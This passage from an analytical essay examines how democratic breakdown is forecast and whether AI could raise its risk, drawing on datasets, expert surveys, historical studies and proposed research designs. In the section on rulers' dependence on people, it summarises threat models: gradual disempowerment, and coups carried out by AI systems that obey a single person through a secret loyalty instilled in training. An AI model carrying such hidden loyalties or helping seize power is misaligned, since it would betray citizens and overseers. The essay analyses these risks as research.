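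Leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy in the data had failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. These limits are a poor guide to the next twenty years, because democracies were still failing at record incomes in the last years of the data. The richest democracy to fail was Malaysia in 2014 in Polity's data, Turkey in 2018 in the Lexical Index, and Hungary in 2018 in both V-Dem's and Freedom House's. The records are recent partly because there used to be few democracies that rich.

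Treisman's estimates for the United States show how little the data can establish about the safest countries. The estimated chance of a breakdown in one year is 0.6 percent with Freedom House's definition, 0.07 percent with V-Dem's, 0.04 percent with Polity's and 0.00002 percent with the Lexical Index. The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest. The lowest implies one breakdown in five million years, which no dataset covering two centuries could support. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously and uses them mainly for comparison. On the Polity measure, for example, Germany's estimated risk in 1932 was 115 times that of the United States in 2018.

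The comparison is useful for judging the risk of breakdown, but much less so for backsliding. The United States' score on V-Dem's liberal index fell sharply in 2025, even though the country had one of the lowest estimated risks of breakdown. Treisman called the alarm "exaggerated" in the draft of the study, but in the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he calls the fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature".

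### The Political Instability Task Force

The best-known attempt to forecast political instability came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes" two years ahead. An adverse regime change is usually a fall of at least six points on the Polity scale within three years, but the collapse of a state or a radical revolution also counts.

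They tested a large number of possible predictors and kept four:

- **Regime type**, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy.
- **Infant mortality**, compared with the world average.
- **Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries.**
- **Severe discrimination by the state** against a minority.

Regime type was the strongest of the four predictors. The riskiest type was a partial democracy in which hostile blocs compete for total victory, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy with the same values on the other three predictors.

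Because instability is rare, Goldstone and colleagues matched each of 117 unstable cases with three countries from the same region and year that had stayed stable. Their model correctly classified slightly over 80 percent of each group. More complicated methods, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

They then asked how an analyst with the model would have done between 1995 and 2004. For each year they estimated the weights from earlier data only, and ranked every country that was not already in conflict. If the analyst had treated the riskiest fifth as a warning list, these would have been the results, in country-years:

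| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| On the warning list | 18 | 233 |
| Not on the list | 3 | 992 |

The list caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks, and none of the 21 came from the safest two fifths of countries. But 233 of the 251 warnings, or 93 percent, were false alarms.

### Why a good model gives so many false alarms

The model caught 86 percent of the outbreaks and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the stable cases. How many of its warnings are right also depends on the base rate:

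share of warnings that are right = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Only 1.7 percent of these country-years led to instability, so the share is:

(0.86 × 0.017) / (0.86 × 0.017 + 0.19 × 0.983) ≈ 0.07

If half of all country-years had led to instability, 82 percent of the same model's warnings would have been correct. Stable cases are so numerous that wrongly flagging a fifth of them produces far more false warnings than there are real outbreaks.

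This makes results from matched samples easy to misread. Goldstone and colleagues report that 87 percent of the cases in the riskiest tenth of their sample experienced instability two years later. But they had built the sample so that a quarter of its cases were outbreaks of instability. In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth contained 14 outbreaks in about 125 country-years, or 11 percent.

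A warning with a 7 percent chance of being right can still be useful. That is about four times the average risk, which may justify sending a diplomat or postponing an investment but does not justify claiming that a particular country is about to collapse.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. The weights came only from earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four predictors and designed the regime categories using data up to 2003, which included most of the outbreaks used to test the model. Four outbreaks were not in that data, and the model put three of them in the riskiest fifth.

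Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in exactly the period that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies that the model had classified as low-risk, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This makes any forecast based on past patterns less reliable, particularly one about a technology that may itself change those patterns.

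### V-Dem's forecasts

In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) built a system for V-Dem that forecasts regimes directly. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. The system estimates each country's chance of dropping at least one category in the next two years, which happens in about 4 percent of cases. Only a drop from either kind of democracy into autocracy is a democratic breakdown in the usual sense.

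V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes a forecasting system that uses over 400 variables, including V-Dem's own indicators and data on income, ethnic groups, coups and armed conflict. It averages the estimates of a regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. V-Dem tested the system's forecasts for 2010–2019, training it for each forecast only on data from earlier years.

The system scored 0.85 on a common measure of ranking, which means that 85 percent of the time it gave a randomly chosen country that dropped a category a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing would score 0.50. On a measure of the share of warnings that are right, averaged over shorter and longer warning lists, the system scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for guessing, but over half the warnings on a typical list were still false.

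Treisman checked the system's first real forecasts, for 2019 and 2020. Seven electoral democracies, including India, Mali and Benin, became autocracies in those years, and the system had ranked three of the seven among the 20 most at risk. Four liberal democracies lost that status, and three of them had been in the top 20. Treisman's own model, which used about nine variables instead of 400, identified four of the seven electoral democracies and all four liberal democracies.

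None of these results is impressive on its own. If there were about 60 electoral and 40 liberal democracies at the time, 20 countries drawn at random from each group would have included two or three of the seven and two of the four. The ten years of test forecasts are much better evidence that the system works. The comparison suggests that hundreds of extra variables add little, as Goldstone and colleagues had also found. So adding a measure of AI exposure to such a model probably wouldn't improve its forecasts noticeably, even if AI has a real effect.

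### Experts on American democracy

Experts can consider things that models leave out, such as a leader's character or a new technology. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor democracy in the United States, has regularly asked several hundred colleagues how likely particular events are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared the answers with what happened for 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. An average of 254 experts forecast each event.

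The experts gave these 69 events an average probability of about 45 percent, and 22 percent occurred. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the figures were 44 and 11 percent. But many events in each survey depend on the same election, so they provide less evidence than 69 independent events would.

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic but still overestimated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. Experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, which is also relevant to the dispute over pessimism among the people who code democracy indices.

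Little scored the forecasts by their squared error, with an outcome of 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

squared error = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Two changes improved the experts' score considerably:

| | Without correction | Corrected for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
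| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Taking the median cancels many individual mistakes but not a bias that most experts share. The correction addresses that bias by replacing each forecast with how often events with similar forecasts had occurred.

A forecaster who knew in advance that 22 percent of the events would happen, and gave every event that probability, would have scored 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). This equals the score of the uncorrected median and beats that of the typical expert. In terms of squared error, the experts' knowledge of particular events gave them no advantage over this forecaster until Little corrected for their pessimism. The correction gave them a large advantage, but Little fitted it to the same 69 events on which he scored it, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

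The experts' knowledge shows in how they ranked the events. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent, only the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter occurred. Of the 16 above 75 percent, 13 occurred. Of the 13 in between, apparently only one did. When most experts are nearly certain of something, they are usually right, but a median of 60 percent has meant that the event was unlikely.

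### Forecasts for the second Trump term

In November 2024 the same group forecast events in Donald Trump's second term, nine of which were still unresolved when Little wrote. Of the four that can now be checked, three happened. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department to drop the remaining cases over the attack on the Capitol. He later told his attorney general to prosecute political opponents, including leading Democrats, and his government fired tens of thousands of civil servants. The fourth, the removal of the Senate's parliamentarian by June 2025, did not happen.

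Three out of four is far more than 22 percent, but it does not show that the experts have stopped being too pessimistic. A forecast that something will happen during a term can prove right in the first month, but it can prove wrong only when the term ends, so early results overrepresent events that occurred. Trump, for example, has until January 2029 to try to stay in office beyond his term. Other forecasts are ambiguously worded, and it is unclear, for instance, whether threatening a broadcaster's licence counts as a "challenge" by regulators.

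The parliamentarian's case had a fixed deadline, so it avoids this problem. Little's correction reduced the experts' median forecast from 50 percent to 14 percent. It made almost no difference to the very high forecast about the Capitol cases. The correction did well on both events, but two events are too few to be much of a test.

Forecasters have also predicted the experts' ratings of American democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a rating of 50 at the end of 2025, and the AI forecaster Mantic expected 52. The experts gave a rating of 60, but those who answered in the days after American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026 gave 56. Measured against that later rating, Mantic's error falls from 8 points to 4.

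The pessimists have been right about some things. The experts' rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began. By July 2026 it had recovered to 60, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), and 11 of 37 possible events of democratic erosion that Metaculus was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had occurred, or 30 percent with five months left. That share is higher than the one Little found, but the lists of events differ, so the increase may reflect either a worse period or different questions.

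### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI have mostly expected too little progress, whereas experts on democracy expected too much harm. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

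The biggest misses were in mathematics. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

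Todd's review is informal. He chose which forecasts to revisit and did not calculate a squared error for each group. But the errors over longer periods are too large, and too consistently in one direction, for his choice of examples to explain them. Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, while the actual score was 40.7 percent, and that the forecast was far off for only one of the benchmarks it covers.

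Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This matters for politics because regime change depends on what people and institutions do with AI, not just on what it can do. Forecasters could greatly underestimate how fast AI's abilities improve and still be right that its political effects will take time.

A forecast of AI-driven regime change can misjudge both how much AI exposure will rise and how much that rise will affect the risk of breakdown. Suppose a forecaster expects exposure to rise by 10 points and thinks every 10 points will increase the risk by 20 percent, but exposure will actually rise by 20 points and every 10 points will increase the risk by 10 percent. The forecast of a 20 percent increase is correct only by luck. If the forecaster reads Todd's article and corrects only the estimate of AI progress, the forecast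 doubles to 40 percent, which is twice the true increase.

Choosing different forecasters does not solve the problem. Little mentions research on existential risk in which experts on each danger were much more pessimistic than superforecasters. Superforecasters might therefore be better at forecasting the politics, but they did worst at forecasting AI.

AI systems can now help with some of this forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. An example is "How much would faster adoption of AI raise the risk of democratic breakdown?" Nobody can score the answer directly, because only one rate of adoption will occur.

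### How long it would take to notice an effect

If AI started to increase the rate of democratic breakdown in every country, how many years would pass before a researcher could detect the increase from the number of breakdowns?

If AI raised the rate of democratic breakdown by half, a researcher would need about 29 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. This assumes 90 democracies and a normal breakdown rate of 1.5 percent a year, which lies between the estimates from the four datasets. That rate produces 1.35 breakdowns a year, or about 39 in 29 years, compared with about 59 at the higher rate. The researcher would have to count at least 53 for the excess to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 8 years.

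This assumes that the researcher knows exactly how many breakdowns would have happened without AI. A comparison between countries avoids that assumption. Divide the 90 democracies into a high-exposure and a low-exposure half, and suppose that AI doubles the rate in the first and leaves the second alone. Two thirds of all breakdowns should then happen in the high-exposure half, instead of one half. The number of breakdowns needed to tell these shares apart with 80 percent power is:

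((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.47) / (0.67 − 0.50))² ≈ 68

The numbers 0.50 and 0.47 measure how much a single breakdown varies by chance under each assumption. (The result of 68 uses unrounded figures.) There would be about two breakdowns a year in the two halves together, so the comparison takes 34 years. The base rates found in the datasets give these waiting times:

| Yearly base rate | Rise of half everywhere, old rate known | Doubling everywhere, old rate known | Doubling in one half of countries |
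|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (Polity, Freedom House) | 34 years | 10 years | 39 years |
| 1.5% | 29 years | 8 years | 34 years |
| 2.2% (V-Dem) | 20 years | 6 years | 23 years |

V-Dem records breakdowns at a higher rate, which shortens the wait for enough cases to test a forecast. But if some of its extra breakdowns are countries whose scores fluctuated slightly around the cutoff, the wait shortens by less than it appears to.

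Researchers would need longer than the table shows because they do not know the old rate exactly. If they estimated it from the 22 breakdowns of 2000–2018, they would need about 20 years instead of 10 to detect a doubling. They could not reach 80 percent power to detect a 50 percent increase with any amount of later data, because their estimate of the old rate would remain too uncertain.

Breakdowns also come in waves. V-Dem reports that the share of countries dropping a category in a given year has ranged from 1.4 to 10 percent, which is more variation than chance would produce if countries were independent. A decade with many breakdowns could therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI. Comparing the more exposed half of countries with the less exposed half helps only if the wave affects both equally, and the two halves would probably differ in wealth and region.

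Rich, old democracies are a partial exception. If 30 of them each have Treisman's Polity-based risk for the United States, the expected number of breakdowns among them in ten years is about 0.1, and the probability of two is below 1 percent. With the Freedom House estimate, the expected number is nearly two. A few breakdowns would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed only if the lower estimate is right, and they would not by themselves show that AI was the cause.

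### Using democracy scores instead

Researchers can get more information from continuous scores, because a country's score can move in any year while a breakdown is rare. Take the same two halves of 45 countries, and suppose that scores on V-Dem's electoral index typically drift by 0.10 in ten years for reasons unrelated to AI. The smallest difference between the halves that a researcher could detect with 80 percent power after ten years is:

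2.8 × 0.10 × √(1/45 + 1/45) ≈ 0.06

This is a large effect, about one and a half times the fall in the index's world average between 2012 and 2022, but it may be no larger than the effects in the table. In Treisman's model of V-Dem's data, a democracy whose electoral index is 0.06 lower has slightly more than twice the risk of breaking down the next year. If that relation holds, researchers could detect in ten years of scores an effect that would take 23 years to detect in V-Dem's count of breakdowns.

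Democracies with lower scores break down more often, but this pattern might not hold for a decline caused by AI. The pattern exists partly because these countries are closer to the threshold for autocracy, and partly because of their history and institutions, which a fall in the score does not change. A fall of 0.06 could turn a borderline democracy into an autocracy, but it would leave Denmark far from the threshold.

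Scores also bring back the problem of coders' judgement, since coders who expected AI to do harm might give high-exposure countries lower scores. They would be much less likely to record a coup that didn't happen, but identifying breakdowns in which an elected leader slowly dismantles democracy also takes judgement.

Averages can also hide the most important outcome, the collapse of democracy in a single country. If AI destroyed democracy in one of the 45 high-exposure countries and lowered its score by 0.5, the group's average would fall by only 0.011, less than a fifth of the smallest change the researcher could detect. Collecting scores monthly instead of yearly would not help much, since most of a country's score carries over from one period to the next. More precise scores would reduce only the drift that comes from measurement error, because the rest is real political change unrelated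 to AI.

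## What evidence could support a forecast of AI-driven regime change

Counting democratic breakdowns would take decades to reveal even a large effect of AI, so an earlier forecast needs other evidence. Some writers doubt that past data could settle the matter. In every country and year on record, rulers have depended on other people to fight, administer, work and pay taxes. If AI ends that dependence, the statistical relationships found in past data may no longer hold.

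### The argument from rulers' dependence on people

The argument has four premises:

- Rulers have needed large numbers of soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
- This need restrains them, because the people they need can refuse to cooperate or demand something in return.
- AI could do most of the work that these people do.
- Once it does, the restraint will weaken.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, draws the argument from research on the origins of democracy. Elites shared power partly because they needed willing soldiers, taxes to pay for wars and, later, educated workers. If machines fight the wars and run the factories, elites will still bear the cost of democracy, such as higher taxes on the rich, but will get much less in return.

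Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think AI-driven regime change could happen slowly and without anyone plotting it. States would replace officials and soldiers with AI because AI is cheaper and rival states are doing the same. In their milder scenario, people still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws, and citizens lose influence without losing any rights. Most democracy indices would probably miss much of this, so a forecast of regime change covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

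*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a sudden seizure of power. Anyone who attempts a coup today has to win over soldiers and officials, or at least keep them from resisting. A head of state or the head of an AI company might not have to if AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials and obeyed only that person, either openly or through a secret loyalty instilled in training.

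The premise that rulers have needed people is the safest of the four. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff the security services. Foreign troops and oil money have only reduced the number of citizens rulers needed.

It is less clear that needing people's labour restrains rulers, because they can also get it by force. Stalin's Soviet Union depended on millions of workers and sent many of them to labour camps. People gain bargaining power from being useful only if they can withhold their work together and survive the response. Democracies also give the vote to people whose labour they hardly need, such as pensioners, so something other than usefulness must protect those people's rights.

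Supporters of the argument often point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose rulers spend heavily on their citizens. The comparison works better as a claim that such governments can provide for people without giving them a say. But Norway, which was already democratic when it found oil in 1969, also earns a great deal from it and has remained one of the world's most secure democracies. Non-tax income may help an autocracy stay closed without bringing down an established democracy.

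Whether AI can replace the people rulers need is partly a technical question, but the best objection is political, because a ruler who replaces soldiers with AI still depends on the people who build, power and repair it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that governments which buy the most advanced AI hand some authority to its developers, whose rules are built into the models. Those rules could obstruct a would-be dictator. However, a ruler can bribe or threaten a thousand engineers more easily than a million taxpayers, and the engineers' employer may be the one seizing power.

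Finally, people may notice what is happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the strikes, protests and new laws that a threat on this scale would provoke. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to get harder over time, because companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Citizens still have both the vote and their economic value, so much depends on whether they use them to regulate AI before their economic value is gone. Jedlička does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and expects serious social conflict, which can bring down a democracy. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less certain of the outcome, but not necessarily to expect a better one.

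### Why past estimates may not apply

A statistical estimate is safest within the range of conditions that produced it. Suppose a government orders its police to crush a protest:

share of the work left undone = share of officers who refuse × share of the work that people still do

Suppose that 40 percent of police officers would refuse an order to crush a protest, and that the order fails if at least 20 percent of the work is left undone. Without AI, 40 percent is left undone and the order fails. If AI does 30 percent of the work, 28 percent is left undone (0.4 × 0.7) and the order still fails. If AI does 60 percent, only 16 percent is left undone and the police crush the protest. A researcher with data only from countries where AI does up to 30 percent of police work would find that AI makes no difference to whether such orders succeed. That finding would be correct for those countries,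 but it would not hold once AI did more than half of the work.

People may also change their behaviour in response to the technology. The economist Robert Lucas made this point more generally in 1976, arguing that a relation estimated under one policy can stop holding under another because people adjust to the new policy. This is now known as the Lucas critique. In the 1960s, for example, higher inflation seemed to go with lower unemployment. When governments tolerated more inflation, workers and companies came to expect it, and unemployment rose anyway. In the police example, officers who expect machines to replace them might become more willing to refuse the order. If 60 percent refuse, even with AI doing 60 percent of the work, 24 percent of the work is left undone and the order fails again.

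Something similar may have happened to the relation between income and democracy. Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, point out that weapons and civilian industry developed together in Western Europe, so citizens' demands for rights grew along with their rulers' means of repression. Elsewhere, rulers imported tanks and aircraft long before their economies caught up. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, their post on The Journal of Politics blog, concludes that Western Europe's experience will not generalise to other regions. If they are right, an observer in 1900 who expected the rest of the world to follow Europe's path would have overestimated how democratic it would become.

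These problems weaken both reassuring and alarming forecasts. Someone who cites the history of conscription as evidence that rulers' needs protect democracy is also relying on past data, so they can't dismiss the same history when it contradicts their view.

### Mass armies and the vote

Conscription allows the most direct test of whether rulers' need for people wins them rights. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, compared countries from 1817 to about 2000, leaving out those where all men could already vote. That left 1,371 country-years, in which governments extended the vote to more men 47 times. The model controls for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals. It gives these yearly chances of an extension:

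| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the combination of conscription and war has a clear statistical association with extending the vote. This fits a bargain in which men who have to risk their lives get the vote in exchange. Germany introduced universal male suffrage in 1871, just after its war with France, and Britain gave all men the vote in 1918. Ingesson and colleagues also checked extensions that applied only to women, whom these countries did not conscript on any scale, and found no comparable effect. The result held when they compared each country only with itself over time.

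There were only 47 extensions, and few of them can have come while a conscript army was at war, so the 11.9 percent figure is imprecise. A large war can also change politics in other ways, for example by discrediting the old elite or bringing women into the workforce.

The same study gives much less support to the fear that democracy will fail once rulers no longer need soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues found no relation between conscription and transitions to democracy, democratic breakdowns or coups, though breakdowns are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The end of conscription in several countries offers another rough test. The United States ended the draft in 1973, France phased it out by 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and none of them withdrew the right to vote. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so their experience does not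 show what would happen if they no longer needed them either.

Researchers also disagree about why elites gave way. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of voting rights worldwide, concludes that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to the threat of revolution, and to women for electoral reasons. When Earl Grey introduced Britain's electoral reform, he reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since strikes and mass protests can bring down a government without guns. The dispute matters for AI because, if elites gave way out of fear of revolt, AI that helps the police would threaten democracy more than AI that replaces soldiers at the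 front.

Rulers can also win people's loyalty without sharing power. In a working paper, Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that when states switched to mass armies, elites provided more public services and took less for themselves, but also promoted a common national identity so that people would be willing to fight (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017).

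### Modern weapons and revolt

Technology has reduced the need for soldiers before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth.

In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) studied how weapons that a government could use against its own people affected politics. They recorded when each independent country adopted 29 such weapons between 1820 and 2010. The categories were small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters (University of Copenhagen, 2023). At a given level of income, autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to democratise as those with less advanced ones. Resistance to the regime made democratisation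 more likely only where weapons were not ahead of economic development.

A frightened autocrat may buy more weapons, so Hariri and Wingender used the extent of each weapon's earlier adoption in other countries, especially nearby ones, as an instrument. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, re-ran the analysis and found that the main results hardly changed when they gave newer weapons more weight or left out any single country, decade or region. They were less sure about the instrument, which Hariri and Wingender had reported was unrelated to income, trade and war. In a test that shuffled the instrument's values at random, its relations with all three appeared statistically significant. The test may exaggerate their significance, because shuffling can break up the instrument's natural pattern across years and neighbouring countries. Still, nearby countries share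 trade and political ideas as well as weapons, so the estimate may include some of the effects of trade and ideas.

This is the closest historical parallel to security AI, since both can let a small loyal force control a large crowd. The result is fairly good evidence that such technology helps autocracies survive. But it concerns autocracies that did not open up, and forecasting democratic breakdown requires evidence about democracies that fell.

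### Estimating each link in a chain

One way to make up for the shortage of breakdowns is to divide the supposed effect into steps that happen more often. For a takeover by an elected leader, the steps might be that the government automates much of its security force, that fewer people are then in a position to refuse orders, and that more attempts at a takeover succeed. If the other democracies are unaffected, then:

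change in breakdown rate = share not automated + share automated × change in success rate × change in number of attempts

Suppose 30 percent of democracies automate enough to raise the success rate of leaders' attempts to end democracy from 40 to 60 percent. The overall breakdown rate would then be 1.15 times the old one (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.5). If the better odds also led leaders in those countries to make 50 percent more attempts, it would be about 1.4 times the old rate (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.5 × 1.5).

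The data would come from police and army payrolls, contracts, court records of refused orders, and a list of attempted takeovers, including failed ones. Researchers could compare each force before and after it automates, and with forces that automate later. Collecting adoption dates is feasible, as *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) shows for 31 kinds of weapon in all states.

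The main flaw is that researchers would estimate the links in different places. Combining a result about refusals by one country's police with a result about takeovers elsewhere may not give a true result for either place. The chain also leaves out other routes, such as inequality and the concentration of capital in a few hands, which Boix focuses on in a chapter on AI and democracy. Those would need a chain of their own.

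The claim that AI endangers democracy in this way would be much weaker if automated police forces needed as many people as before, or if officers in automated forces refused illegal orders and takeovers failed just as often as before. A good estimate of zero effect for any essential link in this causal chain rules out the whole chain, even if the other links are strong.

### Late releases, languages, bans and chips

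A regression with year effects cannot detect any harm that reaches all countries at once, so researchers should look for places that got an AI system late for reasons unrelated to their politics.

Companies sometimes release a model in some countries before others. Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but to the European Union only in July. Researchers could compare monthly surveys, complaints to election authorities or the volume of political messages between countries that had the model and countries still waiting for it. These delays last only months, however, and often come from privacy law, which is itself a product of politics. Users can also get round them with software that hides their location.

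Language differences create longer gaps in access to capable AI, because models usually work worse in languages with little written material online. When a new version suddenly becomes good at one of these languages, researchers could compare its speakers with other people in the same country, before and after the change. In Ethiopia, for example, they could compare Amharic and Oromo speakers, using models' test scores in each language and surveys that record which language people speak at home. The main risk is that the groups were already diverging politically, as they might during a civil conflict.

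Bans can start and end abruptly. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. If AI-written propaganda affects what people believe, the amount in circulation or its effect should have dipped in Italy during the ban but not in Spain. But four weeks is short, propagandists could work from abroad, and ChatGPT was one of several ways to produce text.

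Chip controls, such as the restrictions the United States placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, might affect governments more directly. Researchers could compare security agencies that had stockpiled chips with similar agencies that had not, and check whether the second group delayed new systems. A simple comparison of China with countries outside the controls would be misleading, because the United States chose its targets for political reasons. Agencies can also smuggle chips in or use older ones, which are good enough for many cameras.

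In all of these cases, a null result would count against the claim only if it were precise enough to rule out an effect of the required size, such as a 5-percentage-point fall in people's willingness to join opposition parties. Most of these comparisons also concern opinions or the work of particular agencies, so they can support one step in a causal argument but cannot measure the effect on a regime.

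### Systems bought but not yet switched on

Cities that buy facial recognition differ from cities that don't, which complicated the Chinese studies of the technology. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing only cities that bought it. Police often wait months between signing a contract and using the system, because cables arrive late or the software doesn't work with old cameras. If some cities wait longer for such reasons, researchers could compare them with cities where the system is already running.

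Imagine two groups of cities that all bought a system in the same year and had 20 protests each. The first group switches it on a year later and has 14 protests in the following year. The second is still waiting for cables and has 18. The estimated effect is four fewer protests per city:

(14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4

Protests should then decline in the second group too, once its system starts. The contracts are often public, and researchers could find the start dates in acceptance tests, maintenance bills, electricity use or the first court cases that rely on the system.

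The main flaw is that the police may hurry the installation where they expect trouble. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only delays on the supplier's side, such as a factory fire or a shortage of parts. Visible cameras may also frighten people before the cameras work, which would make the estimate of the software's effect too small. This fear would be worth measuring separately.

If protests fell after a government bought the software but did not fall further once it was running, the AI itself would probably not be responsible. A general crackdown or fear of the cameras would be a better explanation. A drop when the software started running would support the claim that AI helps control people, but the regime might have survived even without that drop.

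### Studying breakdowns and failed takeovers

Researchers can also study each breakdown in detail to judge whether it would have happened without AI. They would establish who ordered the system, when it started working, what it did during the takeover and what the organisers had planned to do if it failed. The best sources would be internal orders, system logs, trial evidence and interviews with officers who took part or refused.

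In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) used public documents to trace six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use. The systems include number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, and policing systems in China and Russia. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as police access to administrative data and safeguards that users ignore. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. Because the features also exist in countries that remain democratic, finding them in a democracy that breaks down would not show that they caused the breakdown.

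A study of breakdowns therefore needs failed takeovers for comparison. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and legislators got into the building and voted down the decree within hours. In Brazil, the commanders of the army and air force refused to join Jair Bolsonaro's plot to stay in power after the 2022 election. Both cases support the premise that rulers are restrained by their need for people, although here those people were a small number of soldiers and commanders, not taxpayers or workers. Researchers could ask which of the soldiers' and commanders' tasks an AI system could have done, and whether commanders would have had to approve its use.

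Hindsight is the main weakness of this approach. After a takeover, investigators may give AI too much credit because it is widely discussed, or too little because important records are secret. They can reduce the first problem by having some investigators assess the evidence without knowing whether the takeover succeeded. The claim would be weaker if takeovers mostly succeeded through loyal soldiers and ordinary police work, or if they failed just as often where security forces relied on AI as where they did not.

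### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers who explain a democratic breakdown after it happens can nearly always find a role for AI. They have less freedom to do so if they publish their predictions beforehand, with a deadline, a probability for each named country and the dataset they will use to check the results. They should also publish a second set of predictions based on income, age of the democracy and other familiar factors but not AI, then compare the accuracy of the two sets.

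Suppose someone names 20 democracies where AI exposure is rising fast and predicts that each has a 37 percent risk of breakdown in the next ten years. A second forecast, which ignores AI, gives each a 14 percent risk. The first forecast implies about seven breakdowns and the second about three. Exactly three breakdowns would be about 11 times as likely under the forecast without AI, and exactly seven would be about 16 times as likely under the forecast with AI. Five would be almost equally likely under both.

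The main flaw in these ratios is that they assume the breakdowns are independent, when one regional crisis could topple several of the 20. Forecasters could reduce this problem by spreading the list over several regions. They could also register predictions about events that happen sooner and more often, such as whether a government replaces human approval of arrests with an automated system, or whether its leader then evades a term limit. Evidence against the claim, or at least against anyone's ability to use it, would be forecasts that included AI repeatedly scoring no better than those that left it out.

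### A worked forecast

Take an average democracy with a breakdown rate of 1.5 percent a year. Its risk over ten years is:

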